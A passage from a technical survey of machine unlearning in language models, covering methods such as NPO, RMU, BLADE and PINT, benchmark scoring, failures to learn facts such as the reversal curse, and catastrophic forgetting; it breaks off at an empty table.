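$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r = 1$, so the weight is 1 and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. With β = 1, once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the weight is 0.02/1.01 ≈ 0.0198, so NPO's update is about 2% the size of gradient ascent's.

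| Probability relative to the original | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 1/10 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1/100 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With a small β, NPO behaves almost like gradient ascent. With a large β, it can stop too early on long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 20 tokens becomes 20% less likely, the answer's probability falls to 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012 of its original value, although the model may still produce every word of it. SimNPO, a later variant, adjusts for the length of the answer and doesn't need the original model for comparison.

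Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression, the distance of the weights from their starting values grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

On TOFU's 5% task, only the NPO variants reached a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss did so while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With a heavier retain loss, it also succeeded when the forget set contained 50% or 90% of the authors. These results somewhat overstate every method's performance, because Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at the epoch where each one's forget quality peaked.

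Giving the retain loss more weight, up to twice that of the NPO term, improved both forget quality and general performance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while the NPO term removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Forget quality fell when the retain loss had five times the weight of the NPO term.

Zhang and colleagues aim to match the retrained model and measure success against it. But the weight $W$ depends only on the original model, so NPO can stop before the probability falls to the retrained model's level or push it below that level.

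### Replacement answers

For every token in the novels, Eldan and Russinovich estimated what a model not trained on the novels would have predicted. They made this estimate in two ways, combined the results, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to predict the combined estimate instead of the original token.

The first way exploits the fact that it is easier to teach a model more about a text than less. Eldan and Russinovich trained a copy of the model further on the novels and looked at which logits rose. If $v_{\text{base}}$ stands for the original model's logits and $v_{\text{more}}$ for the further trained copy's, the generic prediction is

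$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{more}} - v_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 10 and "her" a logit of 7, and further training raises "Ron" to 13 while "her" stays at 7. With α = 2, the generic logit for "Ron" is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, so "her" becomes the top prediction. The formula fails if further training raises only "Hermione", because "Ron" then keeps its high score.

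The second way replaces expressions peculiar to the novels with generic ones. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to list about 1,500 such expressions from passages of the novels, with a replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They made these replacements, recorded what the original model predicted for the altered text, and trained the model to make the same predictions for the unaltered text. They had to correct for inconsistencies, since a character called Harry at the start of a sentence could otherwise introduce himself as Jon at the end.

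Fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for pretraining. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director. Its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 43.9% to 41.6%, and six other scores changed less.

Eldan and Russinovich said they aimed to imitate retraining without the Harry Potter novels, though they had no such model to compare with. The result probably overshoots that aim. The internet is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter, so a model trained on everything except the novels could still identify him. In practice, they were attempting concept removal. Some of the material also remained. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argues that the removal is harder than reported, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through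 the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes how questions in Russian still brought out the facts. Eldan and Russinovich expected trouble with non-fiction and textbooks.

UNDIAL, a later method, also trains on replacement predictions, but it makes them by lowering the logits of the tokens to be forgotten in the original model's output. A cruder method is to train the model to answer "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also gave that kind of answer to questions about common knowledge. The method aims only to change the output, since a model retrained without the data on an invented author would make up an answer about that author instead of declining. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes examples in which guardrails, used in place of unlearning, suppress what Llama-2-7B-chat has learned about Hagrid and Hermione, so that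 it answers as if it had never encountered them.

### Representation misdirection

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the numbers inside the network instead of its predictions. When a model processes a token, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, its *representation*. Let $z_1, \dots, z_m$ be the representations of $m$ tokens from the forget set at one chosen layer, each with $d$ numbers. RMU picks a random direction $u$ once, and pulls all of them towards the same point, $c$ units away from zero in that direction:

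$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{md}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert z_j - c\,u \rVert^2$$

The retain term penalizes any change in the representations of retained text. In the usual setup, RMU computes its loss at layer 7 and adjusts some of the weights in layers 5 to 7, so it needs less computation than methods that compute their loss from the model's output. If every hazardous token has the same representation, later layers can't distinguish between them.

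The first draft of *The WMDP Benchmark* used a forerunner of RMU called CUT, with a direction that had a meaning. CUT compared the model's representations of "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic, and shifted the forget set towards the novice. Its results on two open models were as follows:

| Score | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
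|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, which hides large drops in individual subjects. Zephyr's scores fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget sets, including on introductory material.

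Shkabrii and colleagues built a benchmark to test how precisely RMU removes knowledge. They taught Llama-3.2-1B the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them. RMU reduced accuracy on those occupations to about the level of guessing, but accuracy on the same people's majors also fell, from 99% to 19%. Tuning the layer and other settings did not solve this problem. RMU pulls all representations of the forget set to one point, which erases the differences between people along with their occupations.

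RMU is designed to change a model's output, not to match a model retrained without the removed data. When an automated attack searched for a prompt that would extract hazardous answers, the CUT version of Yi-34B wrote gibberish, whereas a model trained without the hazardous texts would presumably still write sentences. The Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark* nevertheless describes such methods as removing the knowledge altogether, unlike teaching a model to refuse. *The WMDP Benchmark* itself acknowledges that CUT does not stop someone with the weights from reteaching the model the information.

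### Newer methods and the problem of scoring

Methods from 2026 try to give forgetting a natural limit. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, make the model uncertain about each token of the forgotten text, but only up to a point. If $H$ is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's prediction and $V$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, the loss for a token is

$$\max(0,\; \tau \log V - H)$$

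With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and τ = 0.5, BLADE stops raising the model's uncertainty once it matches that of an even choice among about 358 tokens. BLADE alternates between several steps of repair on the retain set and one step of forgetting, and it protects the retain set more strongly after each violation of a set limit. It trains only small add-on matrices, about 0.2% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. Switching them off restores the original model, so an operator who stores them separately still has the original, including everything it was supposed to forget.

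Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared seven existing methods with BLADE on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B. These results are for the 10% task. PDU is another method that sets a limit on the retain loss.

| Model | General performance | Probability of forgotten answers | Word overlap with forgotten answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
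| GradDiff | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.339 | 0.617 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.590 |
| SimNPO | 0.597 | 0.842 | 0.734 | 0.255 |
| RMU | 0.572 | 0.106 | 0.322 | 0.691 |
| PDU | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.797 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

The combined score increases as forgotten answers become less likely, so three methods score higher than the retrained reference. BLADE scores highest because it gives the forgotten answers less than a tenth of the probability that a retrained model gives them. This is a good result for preventing the answers from appearing, but it approximates retraining less well than the result for RMU, which is closest to the reference across all three measures combined. Matching three averages is weak evidence that RMU matches the whole retrained model, especially since RMU isn't designed to do so.

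Other scoring rules avoid this problem. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) measures a model's distance from the retrained reference on MUSE. On WMDP, *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) measures how far a score is from chance (25%) in either direction, so a score below chance earns no credit.

Results also depend heavily on each method's settings. *EvoMU* (2026) reports that RMU removes too little on TOFU's 10% task, while Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found it close to the reference. To reduce this problem, Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 combinations of settings, which took roughly 2,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. For each method, they plotted the best general performance at every level of forgetting and measured the area under the curve. An area of 1 means the method reaches the forgetting target without losing general performance. Forgetting beyond the target does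 not increase the area.

Their own method, PINT, does not push forgotten tokens towards any particular output. Instead, it weakens the statistical link between the final-layer representation $z_i$ and the token $x_i$ that comes next:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $K$ records how similar each pair of representations is, $L$ records whether the tokens that follow them are the same, and $H$ subtracts averages. The loss is high if similar representations tend to precede the same token, and zero if the representations contain no information about the next token.

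PINT's average area was 0.95, compared with at most 0.90 for the six other methods. In the test with invented people, it kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. Another test used a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had added random noise to some of its training texts. Only PINT made the traces of 48 such texts undetectable while keeping most of the model's general performance. It kept 91%, compared with 63% for the next best method.

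PINT can also remove more than retraining does. In one TOFU test, the retrained model still answered questions about an author's gender and birthplace correctly, so removing every link between text and next token would go too far. Shkabrii and colleagues control how much is removed by adjusting the weight on the forget term. At a moderate weight, the unlearned model made up plausible occupations for an author's parents, much as the retrained model did, but at a high weight it mostly gave empty answers.

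Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, try to approximate the retrained model more directly. They train many pairs of small models, one on all the data and one without some of it, and then train another network to predict the retrained model's parameters from the original's. Because this network has to output every parameter, the approach suits small models trained on a lot of data.

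### What removal costs

The largest model in these comparisons is Llama-3-70B. PINT lowered its WMDP cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its MMLU score fell by 0.2 points, from 75.2%. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, that fall could still include a drop of about 11 points in one subject. Most experiments use much smaller models. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for example, covers all three benchmarks with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU's on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

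MUSE News remains difficult. Every method that Shkabrii and colleagues compared lost at least a third of the model's general performance before the model answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as the retrained model. Stopping the model from reproducing the articles word for word was easier. PINT reached the retrained model's level with 91% of general performance intact, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that MUSE News is difficult because the forgotten and retained articles, which all come from the BBC, are too alike. The two sets scored 0.957 on a scale of word similarity from 0 to 1, compared with 0.391 for MUSE Books.

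Li and colleagues found that removing one person, brand or other entity can also degrade a model's knowledge of others that share internal representations with it, even when they have no obvious connection. An operator that checks only the entity it was asked to remove would miss this damage.

Unlearning methods can fail when removal requests are repeated. The method PDU had the best combined score on the MUSE News benchmark, 0.577, but its score fell to 0.02 after a second round of removal. It also collapsed when the forget set was four times as large. Another method, BLADE, kept its score between 0.52 and 0.55 through four rounds.

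None of these experiments altered a model that a company was serving to the public, though Eldan and Russinovich published their altered Llama model for anyone to download, as a demonstration. *The WMDP Benchmark* proposes that commercial providers use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from the model most customers get, and give the original only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

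## Failure to learn from data used in training

A model may fail on a question because it never learned the answer, even though the answer was in its training data. *Failure to learn* means that the developer trained the model on data it was meant to learn from, but the model did not learn what it could have from that data.

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Ada Quill is the author of *The Glass Harbour*", about an invented novelist. The model might be unable to complete the sentence. It might complete it word for word but be unable to answer "Which book did Ada Quill write?" Or it might answer that question but not "Who wrote *The Glass Harbour*?" Each of these is a failure to learn, but a model that can recite the sentence has learned far more of it than one that can't. An operator who has to make the model unlearn the sentence can't tell from a wrong answer how much there is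 to remove.

### Too little capacity or training

A model can store only a limited amount of information. Researchers measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of language models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size. The models could memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the data exceeded that limit, they memorized less about the particular dataset and began to generalize.

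Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured only facts that a model could use. They gave invented people random birth dates, employers and other attributes, so they knew exactly how many bits the facts contained. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. The rate can be lower in other settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters would hold under 800,000 bits and could not be expected to memorize a dataset that takes a million bits to describe.

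These figures are upper limits that take a lot of training to reach. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through web data may expose a model to a famous fact a million times and to an obscure one once.

### Facts that appear rarely

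In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in its training data. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For "Where was Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

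The document count is rough. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. People who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model from scratch. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did badly and differed little.

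Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, investigated how a model can train on a fact and still not learn it. They resumed pretraining OLMo, an open model, from copies its developers had saved during training and published, and inserted passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. The model saw some passages ten times word for word, some in ten different wordings and some only once, with 100 training steps between repetitions. After each step, they measured the log probability the model gave the correct phrase in test sentences.

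The log probability jumped each time the model saw a passage, then sank again. Identical repetitions produced larger jumps than paraphrases but faded faster, so after 2,000 steps the two had gained about the same. If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, then between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic. The model loses the same share of the original gain each time the number of steps doubles. For word-for-word memory in a half-trained model with 7 billion parameters, the constant $a$ was 0.25 after identical repetitions and 0.21 after paraphrases.

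They infer from this a *learnability threshold*, the longest interval between appearances at which a model can still learn a fact. Suppose the gain from seeing a fact once disappears after 10,000 steps. If the fact appears every 1,000 steps, each new gain adds to what is left of the earlier ones, and the model eventually gives the right answer. If it appears every 20,000 steps, the model starts from nothing each time, however long training lasts. The second case counts here as failure to learn because the model never gave the right answer, though it could also be called forgetting.

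The threshold is a hypothesis that Chang and colleagues extrapolated from their inserted passages, and they expect it to vary with how many related facts the data contains. Their measurements suggest that larger models and larger batches would help. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, and cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter. A model late in pretraining gained no more per exposure than one at an early stage.

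### Facts learned in one form only

Repeating a fact often in training is not enough for a model to learn it if the wording never changes. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half.

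The models had memorized the biographies, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were about birth dates, which always came directly after the person's name. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better.

Varying the biographies solved the problem:

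| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about new people |
|---|---|
| One version per person | 9.7% |
| One version, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers called *probes* to read each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one version of each person's biography, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person, so it could not retrieve the employer when a question gave only the person's name. With five reworded and reordered versions, the probe was almost always right as soon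 as the person's name had appeared.

Including the questions in pretraining also helped. Models trained on all the biographies together with questions about half the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one version of each biography.

A model can also learn a fact in one direction only. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of the 30 facts appeared in 30 wordings that put the description before the name. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names. When the training data put the name first, the model scored 50% in the trained direction and zero in reverse.

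Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned the reverse direction slightly, but not well enough to answer. When the training data had put the name before the description, a model prompted with the description gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Models could easily make the same inference when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure was not due to an inability to reason that way.

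GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what data GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it to withhold personal information.

The reversal curse seems to result from what the model has to predict during training. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on one direction of a fact leaves the weights that would store the other direction at exactly zero. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM and 0% for Llama, which has a different training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu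 and colleagues greatly improved reversal by training models on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.

A model that can answer in both directions may still not have learned one reversible fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that such models store the two directions as separate entries, so unlearning one might leave the other in place.

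However, a model is sometimes right not to reverse a statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not always give a valid inverse. If Ada is Tom's mother, then Tom is Ada's child, not her mother.

In the extreme case of memorizing without learning, a network fitted random labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new photos. With real labels, the failure may be temporary. Triantafillou and colleagues note that in *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but starts doing well on new data only after many more training steps.

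### Stored but not recalled

The early experiments on rare facts and reversed questions mostly measured whether models gave the right answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it holds but fails to recall. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, the newest from late 2025, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

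The test of whether a model had stored a fact used the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counted as stored if most of the model's answers on at least one of these tasks were correct. The test of whether the model knew the fact was harder. Without the passage, the model had to answer four questions, two in each direction, and get each right most of the time.

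GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately. When they could first generate intermediate reasoning, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%.

Both of the older problems persist in these models, though mainly as problems of recall:

| Comparison | Model | Easier case | Harder case | Gap with thinking |
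|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular and rare facts stored | Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5% | 94.5% | not applicable |
| Popular and rare stored facts recalled | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 63.3% | 12.5 points |
| Stored facts recalled in direct and reversed questions | GPT-5 | 82.9% | 74% | 2 points |

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that models might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That now looks too pessimistic, although a fact on a little-visited Wikipedia page may still appear in many other documents. Failure to store facts remains the main problem for small models. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the 1-billion-parameter version failed to store 85% of the facts and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%.

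Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since passing one of two tasks is easier than passing all four questions. The effect of thinking is better evidence that the gap is real. When models designed for thinking used it, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not immediately know, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored. Each fact takes only one step to state, so the models probably retrieved most of the answers rather than deducing them.

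Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and fail only to recall it, but the result doesn't establish this, because a model can answer using only the direction it learned. If "Tom Cruise" is one of the options, for example, the model can check whether his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The result is also compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the two directions are separate entries, one of which may be missing.

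*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that reveals less of the answer, supplying only the first token and checking whether the model can produce the rest. To make sure that the hint alone doesn't explain the success, the test compares the correct first token with wrong ones that are equally likely and begin answers of the same type. The paper also cites Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a model sometimes ranked an answer above all the alternatives but never produced it in a very large number of attempts.

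The difference between a fact a model hasn't stored and one it can't recall is crucial for unlearning, though it may matter little to a developer who wants a helpful model. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, so when a strong recent model gives a wrong answer about something on Wikipedia, it is more likely to have stored the fact than not.

### Is there anything to unlearn?

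One might argue that data the model failed to learn does not need unlearning:

1. Unlearning removes the influence of the forget set.
2. Data that a model failed to learn had almost no influence on it.
3. Such data therefore leaves almost nothing to unlearn.

The first premise follows from the definition, but it doesn't hold for concept removal, which also covers examples outside the forget set. The second premise needs evidence.

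In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about examples with low memorization scores. In their experiments with image classifiers, most unlearning methods came closer to the retrained model's accuracy when the original model had memorized the forget set less.

Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, proposed leaving such examples out of the unlearning process to save computation. They estimated each example's influence, removed the least influential ones and retrained the model from scratch. With their best method, a model retrained without about 5,000 of the 50,000 photos in CIFAR-10 still classified nearly all of the removed photos as well as before. Skipping examples of little influence in both the forget set and the retain set cut the running time of existing unlearning methods by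 up to half.

These results mostly concern redundant examples, which are very different from examples that taught the model nothing. The typical cat photo has a memorization score of 0.02 because models nearly always recognize it even without training on it. A fact that a model failed to learn might also score 0.02, if models give the right answer 3% of the time when trained on it and 1% of the time otherwise. The least influential photos in Kleiman and colleagues' study were mainly of planes, cars, ships and trucks, which are easy to recognize from other examples.

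Kandpal and colleagues' retrained model is better evidence of data from which a model learned almost nothing. Removing all the documents about a rare fact barely changed the model's answers, so on those questions the original model was already close to the retrained one. The documents may still have had some influence, since Chang and colleagues' measurements show that a text can temporarily raise the probability of the right answer without making the model give it.

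For other kinds of failure, the second premise is false:

| Failure | What the data left in the model | Anything to unlearn? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact was too rare | At most a slightly higher probability of the answer | Almost nothing |
| The model recites the text but can't answer questions about it | The text | Yes |
| The model learned the fact in one direction | The fact in that direction | Yes |
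| The model memorized labels without generalizing | The labels | Yes |
| The model stored the fact but can't recall it | The fact | Yes |

Even if the argument is limited to examples whose own answers the model never learned to give, those examples can still change its other predictions. The three kinds of forget set from Triantafillou and colleagues, described earlier, do not include examples that have little influence on the model's predictions for those same examples but a large influence on its predictions for others.

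A model can fail to learn a training example and still be changed by it. Suppose a model fits a single number to the values 1, 2 and 9, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 1 of the value. Trained on all three values, the model predicts their average, 4, which is wrong for each of them. Trained without the 9, it predicts 1.5, which is correct for 1 and 2. Both predictions are wrong for 9, so that example's memorization score is zero. Yet its cross-influence on each of the other two is 0 − 1 = −1, the strongest harmful effect possible. Unlearning the 9 would change every prediction from 4 to 1.5.

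A neural network could behave in the same way if it is too small to fit all its data or its training stops early. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a few cat photos are labeled "dog". The network may still call all of them cats, but their gradients have pushed it towards "dog", so it may misclassify some unusual cats that it would otherwise have recognized. The labels that Goel and colleagues swapped did change predictions for new photos, but a large network probably also memorized many of the wrong labels.

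An attacker could exploit this if operators decided what to unlearn by memorization score alone. Kleiman and colleagues assume that an example influences itself most, but the 9 is a counterexample. They also measured each example's average influence on a set of test examples. This average would detect the 9, but it might miss a poisoned photo that affects only a few unusual inputs.

Data with little useful content can also prevent a model from learning other things. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments from 2024, the training data contained seven tokens of junk text for every useful one. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each useful fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000 exposures. If an operator had to unlearn the junk, a reference model retrained without it would store many facts that the original model does not,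 so unlearning would have to add knowledge to match it.

An example's influence can also depend on what else the operator deletes. The threshold learner in Radić and colleagues' proof sets its threshold at the smallest positive example. If the positive examples are at 3, 4 and 9, the threshold is 3 with or without the example at 4, so that example has no influence and the model can stay as it is when someone asks for its deletion. But if a later request removes the example at 3, the correct threshold is 9. An operator who had ignored the first request and kept the 4 in the stored data would set the threshold at 4.

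The argument therefore works only with a stricter second premise, that including the data made almost no difference to any part of the model. The conclusion then follows almost by definition, but the premise is hard to establish. A wrong answer does not establish it, because it is not evidence about the data's effects on other predictions or about facts the model can't recall.

### How failure to learn differs from unlearning

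Failure to learn and unlearning differ in four respects:

| | Failure to learn | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None, since the developer wanted the model to learn | To remove the influence of chosen data |
| Prior state | The model never acquired what the data could have taught | The data has influenced the model |
| Standard | What the developer meant the model to learn | A model retrained without the data |
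| Remedy when the result is unsatisfactory | More exposures, varied wording, training in both directions, a larger model or better recall | Further removal, or retraining without the data |

The same model can fail the standard for learning and come close to meeting the standard for unlearning. Suppose a model names Ada Quill's book correctly 3% of the time, and a model retrained without the sentence about it does so 2% of the time. A developer who wanted the model to know the book would consider 3% a failure, but for an operator who has to unlearn the sentence, it is within one percentage point of the target on that question. Reducing the rate to zero would move the model further from the retrained one.

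Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, show what can happen when an operator tries to remove something the model doesn't know. For each of 20 invented authors from TOFU, they taught a model ten facts and then tried to remove five of them by gradient ascent. In a second run, the forget set also included five facts about the same author that the model had never seen.

| Average probability of the right answer | Before | After removing known facts only | After adding unknown facts |
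|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unknown facts hardly improved the removal of the known ones, but it did much more damage to the model's knowledge of other authors. For one small step of gradient ascent with learning rate η, the increase in the loss on the retained data is approximately

$$\eta \, \langle g_{\text{forget}},\, g_{\text{retain}} \rangle$$

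The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when they point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues found that the retained data's gradient overlapped much more with the gradient from the unknown facts than with the gradient from the known facts. The model also assigns unknown facts a low probability before unlearning begins, and gradient ascent makes its largest updates when the probability is low.

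These facts were never in the training data, so the experiment doesn't directly cover facts that a model trained on but failed to learn. The result would probably be the same, though, because the model gives those answers a low probability too. Kim and colleagues propose asking the model repeatedly about a person and building the forget set from the answers it gives consistently. This should avoid most of the damage from unknown facts, but it could miss facts that the model has stored and fails to recall.

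## Accidental forgetting and deliberately withheld data

In accidental forgetting, later training destroys something a model had learned, whereas unlearning causes such a loss deliberately. A developer can also choose to keep data out of training altogether, which leaves nothing to remove.

### Catastrophic forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network to add. The network first mastered the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, such as 1 + 7, and then trained only on the 17 that include a 2. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the 15th. Researchers call this abrupt loss *catastrophic forgetting*. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list forget the first list gradually.

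Accidental forgetting happens because old and new tasks use the same weights. Suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its old task is to output 4 for the inputs (1, 1). Starting from weights of (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (2, 2). The new task is to output 5 for the inputs (1, 0). Only the first weight affects this prediction, so gradient descent raises that weight to 5 and leaves the second at 2. For the old inputs, the model now outputs 7 instead of 4.

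The model could fit both tasks exactly with weights of (5, −1). Training on both at once would find these weights, but training on the new task alone does nothing to keep the old prediction at 4.

The model that forgot also differs from the retrained reference. A model trained from (0, 0) on the new task alone would end at (5, 0) and output 5 for the old inputs. The model that forgot outputs 7 for them, and its second weight still reflects training on the old task.

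French attributes catastrophic forgetting largely to overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new inputs. Many early remedies reduced this overlap, for example by letting only a few units respond to each input, but networks changed this way generalized less well. Another remedy is to mix old data into the new training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces forgetting in language models, and that text the model generates itself works as well when the pretraining data is unavailable.

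### Examples learned and lost in one training run

A network also forgets while it trains on a single task. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked each training example whenever it came up in a batch. They counted a *forgetting event* when the network got an example wrong after getting it right at the previous check. These counts are lower bounds, because an example can be forgotten and relearned between two checks.

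The network learned 91.7% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and never forgot them in any of five training runs, compared with only 31.3% of the photos in CIFAR-10. The photos it forgot most often tended to be unusual or hard to make out. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the photos random labels, the network either never learned or later forgot every wrong label. Mislabelled and unusual photos also have high memorization scores. Both results presumably arise because other photos do little to help the network predict the labels of these photos.

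These losses are often temporary, because each example returns in the next epoch. To study what happens when examples don't return, Maini and colleagues trained a network until it fitted all its data and then fine-tuned it on other data, according to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024). The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and unusual ones slowly.

### Fading as privacy protection

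If models forget old examples, people whose data came early in training may gain some privacy without anyone deleting that data. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tested this by inserting extra examples into training, continuing without them, and measuring how well privacy attacks worked as training went on.

| Model | Inserted examples | Success of the attack afterwards |
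|---|---|---|
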